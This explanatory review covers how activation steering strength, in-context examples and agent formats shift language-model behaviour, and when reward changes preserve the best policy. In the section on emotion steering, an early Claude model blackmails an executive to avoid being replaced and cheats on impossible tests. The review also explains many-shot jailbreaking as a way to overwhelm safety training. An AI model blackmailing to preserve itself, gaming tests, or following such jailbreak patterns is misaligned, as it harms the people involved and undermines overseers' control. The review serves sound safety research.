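Steering tests small changes more cleanly than fine-tuning because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. A researcher can run the same model at any steering strength α, so random differences between training runs don't affect the results.

### Building a steering vector

Most steering vectors are the difference v between a model's average activations on two sets of text, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't. Researchers usually record the activations at a single layer near the middle of the network, and later add αv to every token's activations at that layer, where α is the steering strength.

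The vector depends on which responses the researcher compares. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau generated 500 responses that expressed a concept such as joy and compared them with either 500 that expressed the opposite or 500 that a model wrote from an empty prompt. Joyful and miserable responses are both emotional, so subtracting one average from the other should cancel most of what they share. Comparing joyful responses with empty-prompt responses would probably leave general emotional language in the vector.

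Different studies often measure steering strength in different units. Some researchers use v unscaled, so α = 1 moves an activation by the full distance between the two averages. Others first scale v to length 1. If the averages are 40 units apart, a strength of 0.5 in the first system equals a strength of 20 in the second.

### The logistic curve

A dose-response curve plots behaviour against steering strength. Pharmacologists often summarise such curves with a four-parameter logistic function, which *Large-scale AI-Ready Data for Anti-Cancer Drug Response Modeling* (2026) fits to cell survival at different drug concentrations. For steering it becomes

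R(α) = floor + (ceiling − floor)/(1 + exp(−k(α − α₅₀))).

The floor and ceiling are the rates that the behaviour approaches at very low and very high strengths. The curve is halfway between them at the half-effect strength α₅₀, and k sets its steepness. Pharmacologists usually put the logarithm of the dose on the horizontal axis, but steering strengths can be zero or negative, so α itself is more convenient.

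If the floor is 5%, the ceiling is 95%, α₅₀ is 2 and k is 3, the behaviour appears in 9% of responses at α = 1, 50% at α = 2 and 91% at α = 3. The curve is steepest at its midpoint. *Exploring Logistic Functions as Robust Alternatives to Hill Functions* (2025) derives a midpoint slope of k/4 for a logistic running from 0 to 1. Here the curve spans 90 percentage points, so the slope is 67.5 percentage points per unit of α. The curve would have a true jump only if k were infinite.

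*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) fitted logistic curves to six models steered towards or away from refusal. In ordinary chat, the half-effect strength for inducing refusal was 4.8 in Llama-3.1-8B, 17.8 in Qwen2.5-3B, 33 in Qwen2.5-7B and 2,320 in Gemma-3-12B. Much of this range reflects the size of each model's activations. Dividing by that size reduced the ratio of the largest value to the smallest from 479 to about 22. The half-effect strength in one model is therefore a poor guide to the strength needed in another.

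The logistic function is also only an approximation. In four of five cases that Pinto checked, a different S-shaped curve fitted better. The fit can be badly wrong if the sweep continues after the model's output breaks down. When OLMo-2-7B worked as an agent, the measured response reached 0.995 at a strength of 30, where only 23% of outputs were coherent, and fell to about zero at 43, where 1% were. The fitted curve put the half-effect strength at 37, where the response was falling, although the response had already passed the halfway level before 30. Pinto excluded this case from the main results. *Leveraging ontologies to predict biological activity of chemicals across genes* (2025) describes the same limit in toxicology, where standard dose-response functions generally can't describe a response that rises and then falls.

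*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler measure for steering with single sparse autoencoder features, the smallest tested strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, 88 of 100 features reached this increase, including 23 at a strength of 2, 39 at 3 and 25 at 5. Features whose directions were close to many others tended to need less strength. A feature can have a "threshold" by this measure even if the refusal rate rises in a straight line, so the measure doesn't show whether behaviour switches abruptly.

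### Why concepts rise while single words come and go

Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain the S-shape with a simplified language model. Its vocabulary divides into separate concepts, such as words of joy and words of sadness, and each context contains words from only one concept. The model has learned the training probabilities perfectly, and it turns an activation into word scores in a single linear step, without attention or normalisation.

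In this model, steering changes the score of each word z by α times

M(z) = average of log p(z) over the positive contexts − average of log p(z) over the negative contexts.

M is high for words that are much more common in joyful contexts than in others. After a softmax, the steered probability is

p_α(z) ∝ p(z) × exp(αM(z)).

This has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with M in place of the reward and α in place of 1/β, so increasing the steering strength α acts like reducing the penalty coefficient β.

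The table shows a made-up case with three possible next words. M is 0 for "fine", 2 for "pleased" and 3 for "ecstatic".

| α | fine | pleased | ecstatic | Joyful words in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 49% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% | 91% |
| 3 | 1% | 31% | 69% | 99% |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 6% | 94% | about 100% |

As steering strength increases, the total probability of joyful words follows an S-shaped curve, but the probability of "pleased" rises and then falls. The logarithm of a word's probability grows at a rate equal to its M minus the current average M. At first the average is near zero, so "pleased" becomes more likely. As "ecstatic" becomes common, the average passes 2, the M of "pleased", and "pleased" becomes less likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every word follows this pattern except those with the highest or lowest M.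 They also prove that words outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than words inside it, which helps keep the steered text on topic.

The formula also limits how steep the curve can be. If P is the total probability of the target concept, it changes at the rate

dP/dα = P(1 − P) × (average M inside the concept − average M outside it).

P(1 − P) is at most 1/4, and the two averages in the table can differ by at most 3, so P can't rise faster than 75 percentage points per unit of α. A very steep curve requires words that are far more common in one set of contexts than in the other.

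Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. For small α, the model's loss increases in proportion to α², while the effect on the concept grows roughly in proportion to α. Doubling a small α roughly doubles the effect but quadruples the increase in loss, so the first small amount of steering adds little loss relative to its effect.

At very large strengths, a real transformer behaves differently from the simplified network because it rescales activations to a standard size before computing word scores. If αv is far larger than everything else in the activation, the rescaled activation points along v whatever the prompt was. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the scores then approach a fixed limit that depends only on the direction of steering. The loss also levels off, since the output can't become any less related to the prompt.

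Tests of these predictions used 11 models, ranging from a few million to several billion parameters, and 12 concepts such as joy, evil and sycophancy. The probabilities of many individual words did rise and fall. At a strength of 200, steering towards evil made words like "horrifying" and "murderous" the most likely, and steering towards mathematics favoured "algebra" and "Pythagorean". The loss was U-shaped around zero and flat at the extremes, as predicted.

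The team measured how often a concept appeared by sampling 32 responses to each of 12 prompts and having another model judge them. The curves of frequency against steering strength were mostly S-shaped, but in some cases punctuation became the most likely output and the text was no longer coherent. Samples of this size can also miss the start of a rise.

The experiments support the general shape better than the formula, because real concepts don't correspond to fixed lists of words. Blackmail, for instance, takes many sentences of ordinary words.

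### When the trait fades again

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B at strengths from 1 to 20 towards 50 behaviours, including talking like a pirate, extraversion, deception and imitating Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored the responses for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question. Trait scores generally rose at first, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, approaching zero at the highest strengths. A minority of behaviours, mostly matters of formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering.

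Trait scores probably fell because the responses stopped making sense, rather than because the trait's influence had weakened. It is hard for a judge to find deception in an incoherent response. In the simplified model the target concept never declines, but that model can't produce incoherent text. Averaged over all trials, steered responses scored 49 out of 100 for coherence and 44 for relevance, compared with about 88 and about 80 when Bas and Novak asked the model to play the part.

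In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation for the breakdown. They estimated distances between activations along paths that stay close to the activations a model normally produces. These paths were often much longer than the straight lines between the same activations, which suggests that normal activations lie on a curved surface. If so, a large step in a straight line can leave that surface and give later layers an input unlike anything in training. Steering along a curve worked better than steering in a straight line in their tests on two small models.

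The best strength isn't easy to predict from the vector. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.05) between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well the vector worked. Vectors built from more examples could be used at higher strengths, at least for a vegan persona. Researchers therefore have to test a range of strengths. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output degenerates, then searching below it.

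### The same push in two models

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, compared how sycophancy responds to steering in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They asked the models 300 philosophy questions, each giving the user's opinion and two possible answers, one of which agreed with the user. The steering vectors represented three critical roles: a sceptic, a devil's advocate and a judge.

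| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user before steering | 59.7% | 84% |
| Steering strength | 2,000 | 200 |
| Average change in log-odds of agreeing, three roles | −0.60 | −1.93 |
| Average change with random vectors | −0.15 | −0.76 |

Qwen's log-odds changed about 32 times as much as Gemma's per unit of steering strength. But Qwen's activations at the steered layer are smaller, and the team used strengths ten times lower for it. Adjusting for this difference in scale leaves a factor of about three. Part of that remaining difference isn't specific to sycophancy, because random vectors of the same length also made Qwen less agreeable. Qwen still seems to respond more strongly, but the difference is much smaller than it appears in the raw curves.

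In Qwen, the judge vector lowered the average log-odds by 1.70 and the sceptic vector by 1.82, but the share of agreeing answers fell by only 4.4 percentage points with the judge vector, compared with 18.1 with the sceptic vector. An answer changes only when a question's log-odds cross zero. The judge vector probably shifted the log-odds of many questions without crossing zero, while the sceptic vector shifted more of those that were already close to zero. A developer who looked only at the share of answers would think the judge vector had very little effect.

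The team tested four positive strengths per model. Sycophancy fell as the strength rose to the values in the table, but the full curves were not monotonic when negative strengths were included. At a strength of 500, some vectors broke Qwen's output. When steered towards a pacifist role, the model repeated the phrase "the truth that is the truth".

### Steering emotions in Claude

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to changing the balance between motives. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then derived a vector for each emotion from the model's activations on these stories. The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, raising only the stated dose made the "afraid" vector more active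 and the "calm" vector less active.

In one set of tests, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair, and it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering towards desperation raised the rate and steering towards calm lowered it. Weakening the "nervous" vector also made blackmail more common. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, steering towards desperation also increased cheating, and steering towards calm reduced it.

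Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but with strong steering the model instead revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Blackmail can rise and fall like this without any threshold or feedback. If the three words in the earlier table stood for holding back, blackmailing and telling everyone, the share of blackmail would climb from 9% to 50% and then drop to 6% as telling everyone replaced it. A tester who counted only blackmail would wrongly conclude that very strong anger made the model safer.

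These results are better evidence of adjustable motives than the cheese vector, because the researchers could both increase and decrease harmful behaviour, whereas the cheese vector worked in only one direction. But desperation isn't a drive towards a particular outcome. The desperation vector may strengthen a drive to avoid replacement, weaken the model's scruples, or make its situation seem more urgent, and we can't distinguish these explanations by the blackmail rate. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that Claude's emotion representations don't shift its motivational state as emotions do in animals. That is a fair objection to calling them emotions, but the vector still affects behaviour.

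An independent experiment, *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, found something similar in Gemma 3 12B, which blackmailed in about two-thirds of runs on a single prompt. Steering along a direction from calm to desperate raised or lowered that rate. The direction that separated runs with blackmail from runs without it controlled the rate much less well, so a difference between averages can evidently reflect a decision without being a good way to change it.

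The released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmails anyone. A change in log-odds that would raise a blackmail rate from 22% to 43% would raise a rate of 0.1% only to 0.27%. A flat curve in the released model would therefore not show that desperation no longer affects whether it blackmails.

### Stable regions

In the simplified model, the log-odds of a concept change fairly evenly with α, and the S-shape comes mostly from the softmax. Experiments on real networks suggest that their layers can add a sharper bend of their own. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activations A and B that two prompts produce after a model's first layer. They replaced A with

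A + t(B − A)

for 50 values of t between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final activations moved.

For very similar prompts, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. For prompts that call for different continuations, it barely changed at first, changed quickly around the middle, then barely changed again. The difference in score between the two most likely next words followed the same pattern, so the softmax can't be the cause. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the borders between these regions became sharper with training and model size, while untrained networks had almost no regions. The team saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. That might be related to Gemma's weaker response in the sycophancy study, but the two experiments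 are too different to tell.

Later layers seem to correct small disturbances. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that the trace of an added vector shrinks exponentially over the following layers. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that the plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the disturbance and the measurement. Each layer rescales its input, so it can add only a bounded amount to the activation. It can therefore cancel a small push but not an arbitrarily large one.

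Depth could sharpen a border, as in the earlier example of a network in which each layer carries out one step of the equation for two competing drives. When the drives are equal, each layer multiplies a small difference by 1.1 near the border at 0 and by 0.8 near the stable values. After 20 layers, the difference has grown almost sevenfold near the border and shrunk to about 1% of its original size near a stable value.

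Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, suggest a different source of stability. In most networks, a few activations are far larger than the rest, and these seem to keep the network's state away from points where its response changes slope. Setting the four largest to zero in a small text model reduced the share of predictions that survived a deliberately chosen disturbance from 59% to 2%.

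In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved activations around a circle and measured how fast the output of a few layers changed. Normal activations lay in basins, where nearby points stay close together, separated by barriers where the output changed quickly. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from helpful answers lay in separate basins. The researchers asked the model why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its response into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations for the rest of the response mostly stayed on the refusal side without further steering.

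If steering works by moving activations between basins, the best strength should move them to the middle of the target basin. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese on 10,000 tokens of web text. With the best fixed strength, 8.2% of the model's top choices were still clearly not Chinese. Choosing a strength for each token from the position of the basin reduced this to 6.6%, and the best possible strength for each token would have given 3.9%. The improvement is modest, but the method doesn't use the model's output to choose strengths, so the basins do seem to help predict where behaviour changes. The refusal result is more of an illustration, since it rests on a couple of prompts.

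### Are any of these curves jumps?

In a standard network that samples its output, any apparent jump in behaviour is a slope, because the output probabilities change continuously with the steering strength α. The "sharp jump" that Janiak and colleagues describe at the border of a stable region must therefore be a steep slope that 50 measurements don't fully resolve.

Some of the curves aren't steep. At the average rate in the sycophancy study, raising Qwen's probability of disagreeing on one question from 10% to 90% would require a strength of about 455, close to the 500 at which its output began to break down. Gemma would need about 14,700, nearly three times the highest strength tested. In these two models, then, sycophancy on a typical question doesn't flip within a narrow range of steering strengths. The borders between stable regions are the best candidates for a very steep response,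 but Janiak and colleagues found them less sharp when they changed the activations after the seventh layer instead of the first, and most steering takes place even later.

Pinto's models always output the most likely token, so the response to a single prompt can change abruptly as steering strength changes. A smooth curve over the roughly 200 prompts therefore comes from prompts switching at different strengths, and the half-effect strength describes the whole set. A developer worried about one dangerous request would need to know the threshold for that request, which can also change with the context.

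Steering could also produce hysteresis through the text the model has already written, since steering a single token was enough to produce a whole refusal in Finlayson and colleagues' experiment. If someone raised α during a conversation until the model refused, then returned it to zero, the model might keep refusing.

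## How context moves the threshold

The same small change can flip a model's behaviour in one context and do almost nothing in another. Dubiński and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o, for example, gave almost no misaligned answers in ordinary chat but many when the prompt asked for an answer formatted as a Python string. Context can shift the balance between two behaviours much as a steering vector does, so it affects how far a model starts from a threshold.

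### A formula for examples and steering

If a user fills a prompt with questions answered as a psychopath would answer them, a language model tends to answer the next question the same way. Attackers use this effect in many-shot jailbreaking, where a long run of bad examples overcomes a model's safety training. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose a formula for how such examples combine with steering. In their notation, m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and α is an exponent.

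They treat the model as a Bayesian reader deciding whether the persona c applies or not (c′). By Bayes' rule, after a prompt x,

log [p(c|x)/p(c′|x)] = log [p(c)/p(c′)] + log [p(x|c)/p(x|c′)].

The first term on the right is the model's initial leaning, and the second is the evidence in the prompt. The probability of answering in character is 1/(1 + exp(−L)), where L is the total log-odds.

Every example in the prompt fits the persona, so an ideal reader would count each one equally and the evidence would grow in proportion to N. Language models learn more slowly as examples accumulate, and their error on the nth example tends to fall as a power law, n^(−α). Bigelow and colleagues discount the evidence to match, basing the discount on these observations rather than on Bayes' rule. Adding up n^(−α) over N examples gives roughly N^(1−α)/(1−α), so the evidence becomes γN^(1−α) for some constant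 γ. If α is 0.5, examples 5 to 9 together count as much as examples 10 to 16.

For steering, they assume that the log-odds of the persona are a linear function of the activations at some layer. Adding m times the steering vector then adds the same amount, am, to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains. They interpret this as a change in the model's initial leaning. If b is the leaning without steering, the total is

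L = am + b + γN^(1−α).

The likelier answer switches where L is zero, which happens at

N* = (−(am + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that L = 2m − 4 + √N. The switch occurs at 16 examples without steering, at 4 with m = 1 and at 36 with m = −1. The next table shows the effect of raising m from 0 to 0.5, which always adds 1 to the log-odds.

| Examples in the prompt | Answers in character, m = 0 | Answers in character, m = 0.5 | Increase in percentage points |
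|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 3 |
| 4 | 12% | 27% | 15 |
| 12 | 37% | 61% | 24 |
| 36 | 88% | 95% | 7 |
| 100 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.2 |

A model that always gives its more likely answer would switch only if the prompt contained between 10 and 15 examples, because with fewer it would stay out of character and with more it would already be in character.

Further training could have the same effect as steering if it changed b. Raising b from −4 to −3 would lower the threshold from 16 examples to 9. If a developer tested the model only with no examples in context, the rate would rise from 1.8% to 4.7%, which a small test could easily miss. With 12 examples in context, it would rise from 37% to 61%.

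The formula also implies that steering against a persona only delays the switch to it. As long as γ is positive and α is below 1, the evidence keeps growing with more examples and will eventually outweigh any fixed amount of steering. The length of the delay depends heavily on α. If α were 0.75 in the example, the switch would take 256 examples without steering, 16 with m = 1 and 1,296 with m = −1.

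### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using five personas. One was psychopathic, one Machiavellian and one narcissistic, while a fourth held that morality is baseless and a fifth that life has no meaning. The team asked each model whether it would say a given statement and recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They used up to 128 examples in a prompt and averaged the results over 100 random sets of examples at each length. For each persona and model, they fitted a, b, γ and α to 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths.

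The formula also predicted the results at steering strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. For the switch points N*, the correlation was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. The formula did equally well on Llama-3.1-70B (0.98), although this larger model adopted the personas after only a few examples.

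Predicting the switch points is a harder test than correlating with the probabilities. Far from the threshold the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so almost any S-shaped curve in roughly the right place would correlate well with them. Even the switch-point test is mostly interpolation, because the fit included every prompt length and usually both weaker and stronger steering. The formula can't predict the threshold for a new persona without data on that persona.

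The fit is good evidence that the effects of examples and steering add in log-odds. It is weaker evidence that the model holds anything like a belief about which persona applies, because the curves would look the same if examples and steering both just raised the score of the same answer.

The additive pattern also breaks down at large steering strengths. In Llama, it held between about −3 and 3 for the first three personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. Beyond some point, the probability of answering in character drifted towards 50%, the level expected from guessing, even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. In the models it affected, steering usually worked at only one or a few layers.

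Most of the evidence comes from yes-or-no answers. In one further test, Llama had to learn a scrambled set of three labels for the sentiment of financial news, and the correlation was 0.96. But the steering was still between two alternatives, the normal labels and the scrambled ones. When a model can comply, refuse or give partial help, the balance can shift between more than one pair of responses.

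### Phases without jumps

Bigelow and colleagues plot behaviour against steering strength and number of examples, and describe two "phases" separated by a boundary, the line where the probability of the behaviour is 50%. They warn that a slight change near the boundary can alter behaviour suddenly and dramatically. In their formula, however, the probability is a continuous function of steering strength, m, and its slope is never more than a/4, so the change across the boundary may be steep or gradual. In the worked example, the maximum slope is 50 percentage points per unit of steering strength. Without steering, raising the probability from 10% to 90% requires increasing the number of examples from about 3 to about 38.

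Single prompts may respond more sharply than this, because averaging curves with different thresholds produces a flatter one. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their formula fits averages better than the raw data. Some prompts may also respond in the opposite direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that a vector that works on average can have a negligible or counterproductive effect on particular inputs. An average a of 2 could mean that every prompt has an a of 2, or that half have an a of 5 and half have an a of −1. In the second case, the average threshold would be a poor guide to any one request.

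Ordinary text also doesn't supply evidence as steadily as a list of matching examples. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories and asked it after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was. The ratings rose and fell with the plot; in one story, the happiness rating dropped when the hero fell into a hole and recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped there. Steering towards an emotion shifted the whole path of the ratings. So during a real conversation, a model might approach a threshold, move away and approach it again, and the effect of a small adjustment would depend on when it was made.

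Steering towards one emotion also changed the ratings for others. For example, steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Ratings for emotions that the model treated as similar tended to move together, so a developer who steers one trait may also move the thresholds for related traits.

### From chat to agents

A change of task can matter as much as a change in the evidence. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) applied vectors for writing styles to summaries and emails, and found that their effectiveness differed significantly from what it had been in the setting where the researchers built and tuned them. Vectors for second-person narration and for structuring text with headers transferred poorly, while the vector for a tweet-like style had a stronger effect than before. More styles lost strength in summaries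 than in emails, perhaps because summaries are usually impersonal.

In *Present but Rescaled*, Pinto (2026) compared ordinary chat with agents that use tools, giving the model word-for-word identical requests in both settings. The agent worked in the ReAct format, in which a model writes a thought, calls a tool and reads the result before continuing. The tools were dummies that returned fixed values. In some experiments, Pinto added a vector built from chat prompts to make the model refuse harmless requests.

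He first summarised the difference between the settings as a ratio, the effect of steering in the agent divided by its effect in chat. At a strength of 24, the ratio for Qwen2.5-7B was at least 3.68. The agent was already refusing nearly everything, so a larger effect might not have shown up. At a strength of 4, the ratio for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.057. From these figures, the agent format seems to greatly amplify steering in Qwen and almost cancel it in Llama.

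But a ratio measured at one steering strength can't show whether context changes the maximum effect of steering or the strength needed to produce a given effect. Suppose refusal rises from 0% to 100% along a logistic curve with the same steepness (k = 0.25) in both settings, but reaches 50% at a strength of 33.0 in chat and 20.6 in the agent.

| Steering strength | Refusals in chat | Refusals in the agent | Ratio |
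|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.4% | 24% | 17 |
| 24 | 9.5% | 70% | 7.3 |
| 33 | 50% | 96% | 1.9 |
| 48 | 98% | 99.9% | 1.0 |

These curves differ only by a sideways shift of 12.4, yet the ratio ranges from 17 to 1. Ratios below 1 can arise the same way when the agent needs more steering than chat does. In a later version of the study, Pinto tested refusal over a wide range of strengths and found that the measured ratios also varied, from about 10 to 0.84 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.07 to 1.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. A researcher could have reported amplification or attenuation in either model, depending on the strength tested.

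Half-effect strengths give a more stable comparison. In Qwen2.5-7B, the half-effect strength for inducing refusal fell from 33.0 in chat to 20.6 in the agent setting. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 4.8 to 5.9. A strength between either model's two values produces less than half the full effect in one setting and more than half in the other. Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear shift.

The result for Qwen2.5-7B is firmer than Llama's. The 95% interval for the change runs from −13.7 to −10.9 for Qwen and from 0.8 to 1.3 for Llama. Llama's interval included zero when Pinto left out the highest strengths, where the vector no longer separated the two settings better than random vectors did. He warns that the data establish only the likely direction of Llama's shift, not its size.

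A sideways shift described the difference between the settings better than a vertical stretch did in all three of these models, but it is still a simplification. Across the whole study, the shift at a quarter of the full effect differed from the shift at three-quarters, so the agent's curve was not exactly the chat curve moved sideways.

### What the agent format changes

The simplest way to represent the agent format in Bigelow and colleagues' formula is as a change in b. The half-effect strength would then move by the change in b divided by −a, and the change in b could be calculated from the refusal rates without steering. Pinto tested this account on Qwen2.5-7B. Its prediction for induced refusal was wrong by 67 percentage points, but it was compatible with his results for sycophancy. The agent format may therefore also change a, the effect of each unit of steering, at least for refusal.

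The failure is stronger evidence against this extension of the formula than against the original results, which concerned lists of examples and yes-or-no answers. The test is also hard if the model rarely refuses harmless requests without steering, because b is difficult to estimate from very low refusal rates.

The agent's longer prompt doesn't seem to weaken the vector much. At a later layer, the vector's measured strength in the agent was 97.5% of its strength in chat for Qwen2.5-7B, and 116% for Llama-3.1-8B. So in Llama, slightly more of the vector reached that layer, but it had less effect. Pinto also considered whether the agent's activations might be larger, which would make the same vector relatively weaker. He argues that this should have moved the half-effect strength in the same direction in every model, but it fell in Qwen and rose in Llama.

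The chat prompt included an instruction encouraging the model to comply and the agent prompt did not, which complicates the comparison. Leaving out the instruction should make refusal easier to induce, so it might explain part of the fall in Qwen2.5-7B, but it can't easily explain the rise in Llama.

### An attempt to predict the shift

Developers would save a lot of testing if they could predict an agent's threshold from measurements in chat. Such predictions may be possible within a single setting. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how well a concept could be read off a layer's activations by converting them directly into word scores. Across 24 families of concepts, this measure correlated at 0.72 to 0.87 with the largest effect steering achieved.

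The measure did not accurately predict how half-effect strength changed between chat and agents. When Pinto used it for this, the average error was 69 units of steering strength, compared with 9.4 for guessing the average change. A second published measure, of how sensitive a model is to disturbances, had an average error of 3.0.

Pinto's predictor used the model's immediate response to the steering vector, before it generated any text. The idea that context shifts the curve's position came from *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. When Pinto predicted each of four cases from the other three, the average error was only 0.28. But the half-effect strength fell in all four, so a rule that always predicted a fall would have got every direction right. The accuracy also depended on the choice of scale, and with the other scales he considered defensible, the predictor did worse than guessing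 the average.

He then registered a prediction for a new model, Gemma-3-12B, before measuring its shift. The prediction failed both criteria he had set in advance, and he reports it as refuted. Four models were probably too few to tell a real pattern from luck, because even a perfect ranking of their shifts would have a two-sided p-value of 0.083.

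## Reward changes that provably leave the policy unchanged

Pinto's failed prediction shows how hard it is to know where a model's threshold is. Some changes to a reward are safe wherever the threshold is, because they never change which policies are best. Others are safe up to a limit that a developer can calculate, at least in principle.

### Changes that are safe at any size

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant multiplies every policy's expected total by the same constant, so their ranking doesn't change. Doubling only the helpfulness score can change which policies are best, because it has the same effect as doubling that score's weight. Likewise, a greedy model makes the same choices if all its learned drives double in strength, but it may choose differently if only one does.

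Scaling does affect a softmax policy, because doubling the rewards is equivalent to halving the temperature. In the earlier example of a borderline request, with w = 0.5 and a temperature of 0.1, doubling all the scores raises the probability of complying from 58% to 79%.

Developers may also want to reward progress, so that a model gets feedback before the end of a long task. This can backfire. Researchers once rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus on every lap. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. The developer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as the share of tests that a program currently passes. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

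γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this addition always preserves the best policies, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) recount in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The reason is that the extra rewards cancel. Over three steps, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

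The intermediate potentials cancel over any number of steps, so only the first and last remain. The definition requires a potential of zero wherever an episode ends, and if an episode never ends, discounting shrinks the last term towards zero. The total is therefore −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. This changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the cyclist gains nothing by riding in circles. A constant bonus for every token would not cancel, because longer responses would receive more of it.

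*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens earlier results on when shaping is the only addition that leaves the policy unchanged in every environment. If the environment is known, a developer can also redistribute reward among an action's possible outcomes, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses a theorem that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when scaling, shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that shaping and redistribution also leave softmax policies unchanged, but scaling does not.

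Even shaping can affect a real training run. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent trained with shaping makes the same updates as one trained without shaping but with different initial action values, which are based on the potential. When two strategies tie, the starting point can determine which one training settles on, as it did in Geodesic's simulations.

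### A margin for every other change

Most reward changes are neither scaling nor shaping, but they can still be small enough to be safe. Let g be the smallest action gap in any situation, and suppose that the reward changes by at most δ per step. By Xu's bound on action values, the best action can then lose at most δ/(1 − γ), and the second-best can gain at most as much. The best action therefore stays best in every situation if

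δ < g(1 − γ)/2.

With a gap of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 0.0005 per step, or 0.05% of the range if rewards run from 0 to 1.

The limit is so low because two actions can lead to paths that never rejoin, so a change could lower every later reward after one action and raise every later reward after the other. If the paths always rejoined after one step, later changes would affect both equally, and the limit would be 0.05. A language model's state is the whole text so far, so two responses that differ in a single token never rejoin, which makes the worst case harder to rule out.

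### Exact ranges for a known change

A developer who knows which quantity will change can often find a much wider safe range. In the example of a borderline request, complying scores higher than refusing by 1.6w − 0.7, where w is the weight on helpfulness. At w = 0.5, this gap is 0.1, so the choice stays the same if w falls by less than 0.0625 or rises to any value up to 1.

If w falls by 0.0625, the totals for complying and refusing each change by 0.05, which is the margin for a single decision with a gap of 0.1. If the developer used the limit of 0.0005 for long tasks, they would let w fall by only about 0.0006, a hundredth of the true range.

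Sensitivity analysis finds exact ranges for longer tasks too. Tan and Hartman (2011), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters*, consider rewards that depend linearly on an uncertain quantity. If that quantity changes by x, the lead of the policy's chosen action over an alternative becomes

c + bx,

where c is the current lead and b is the rate at which it changes. The policy remains best as long as no lead is negative in any situation. Each lead reaches zero at x = −c/b, and the nearest of these points on either side of x = 0 mark the ends of the safe range. In the borderline request, refusing gives a limit of −0.1/1.6 = −0.0625 and partial help gives −0.1/0.8 = −0.125, so refusing sets the limit.

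Tan and Hartman apply the method to a business that decides how many items to order in each period. The business estimates that placing an order costs $40 and that running a backlog costs $100, but is unsure of both figures. The table shows how far these costs can change before a different ordering policy becomes best.

| What changes | Largest safe fall | Largest safe rise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering cost | 46% | 4% |
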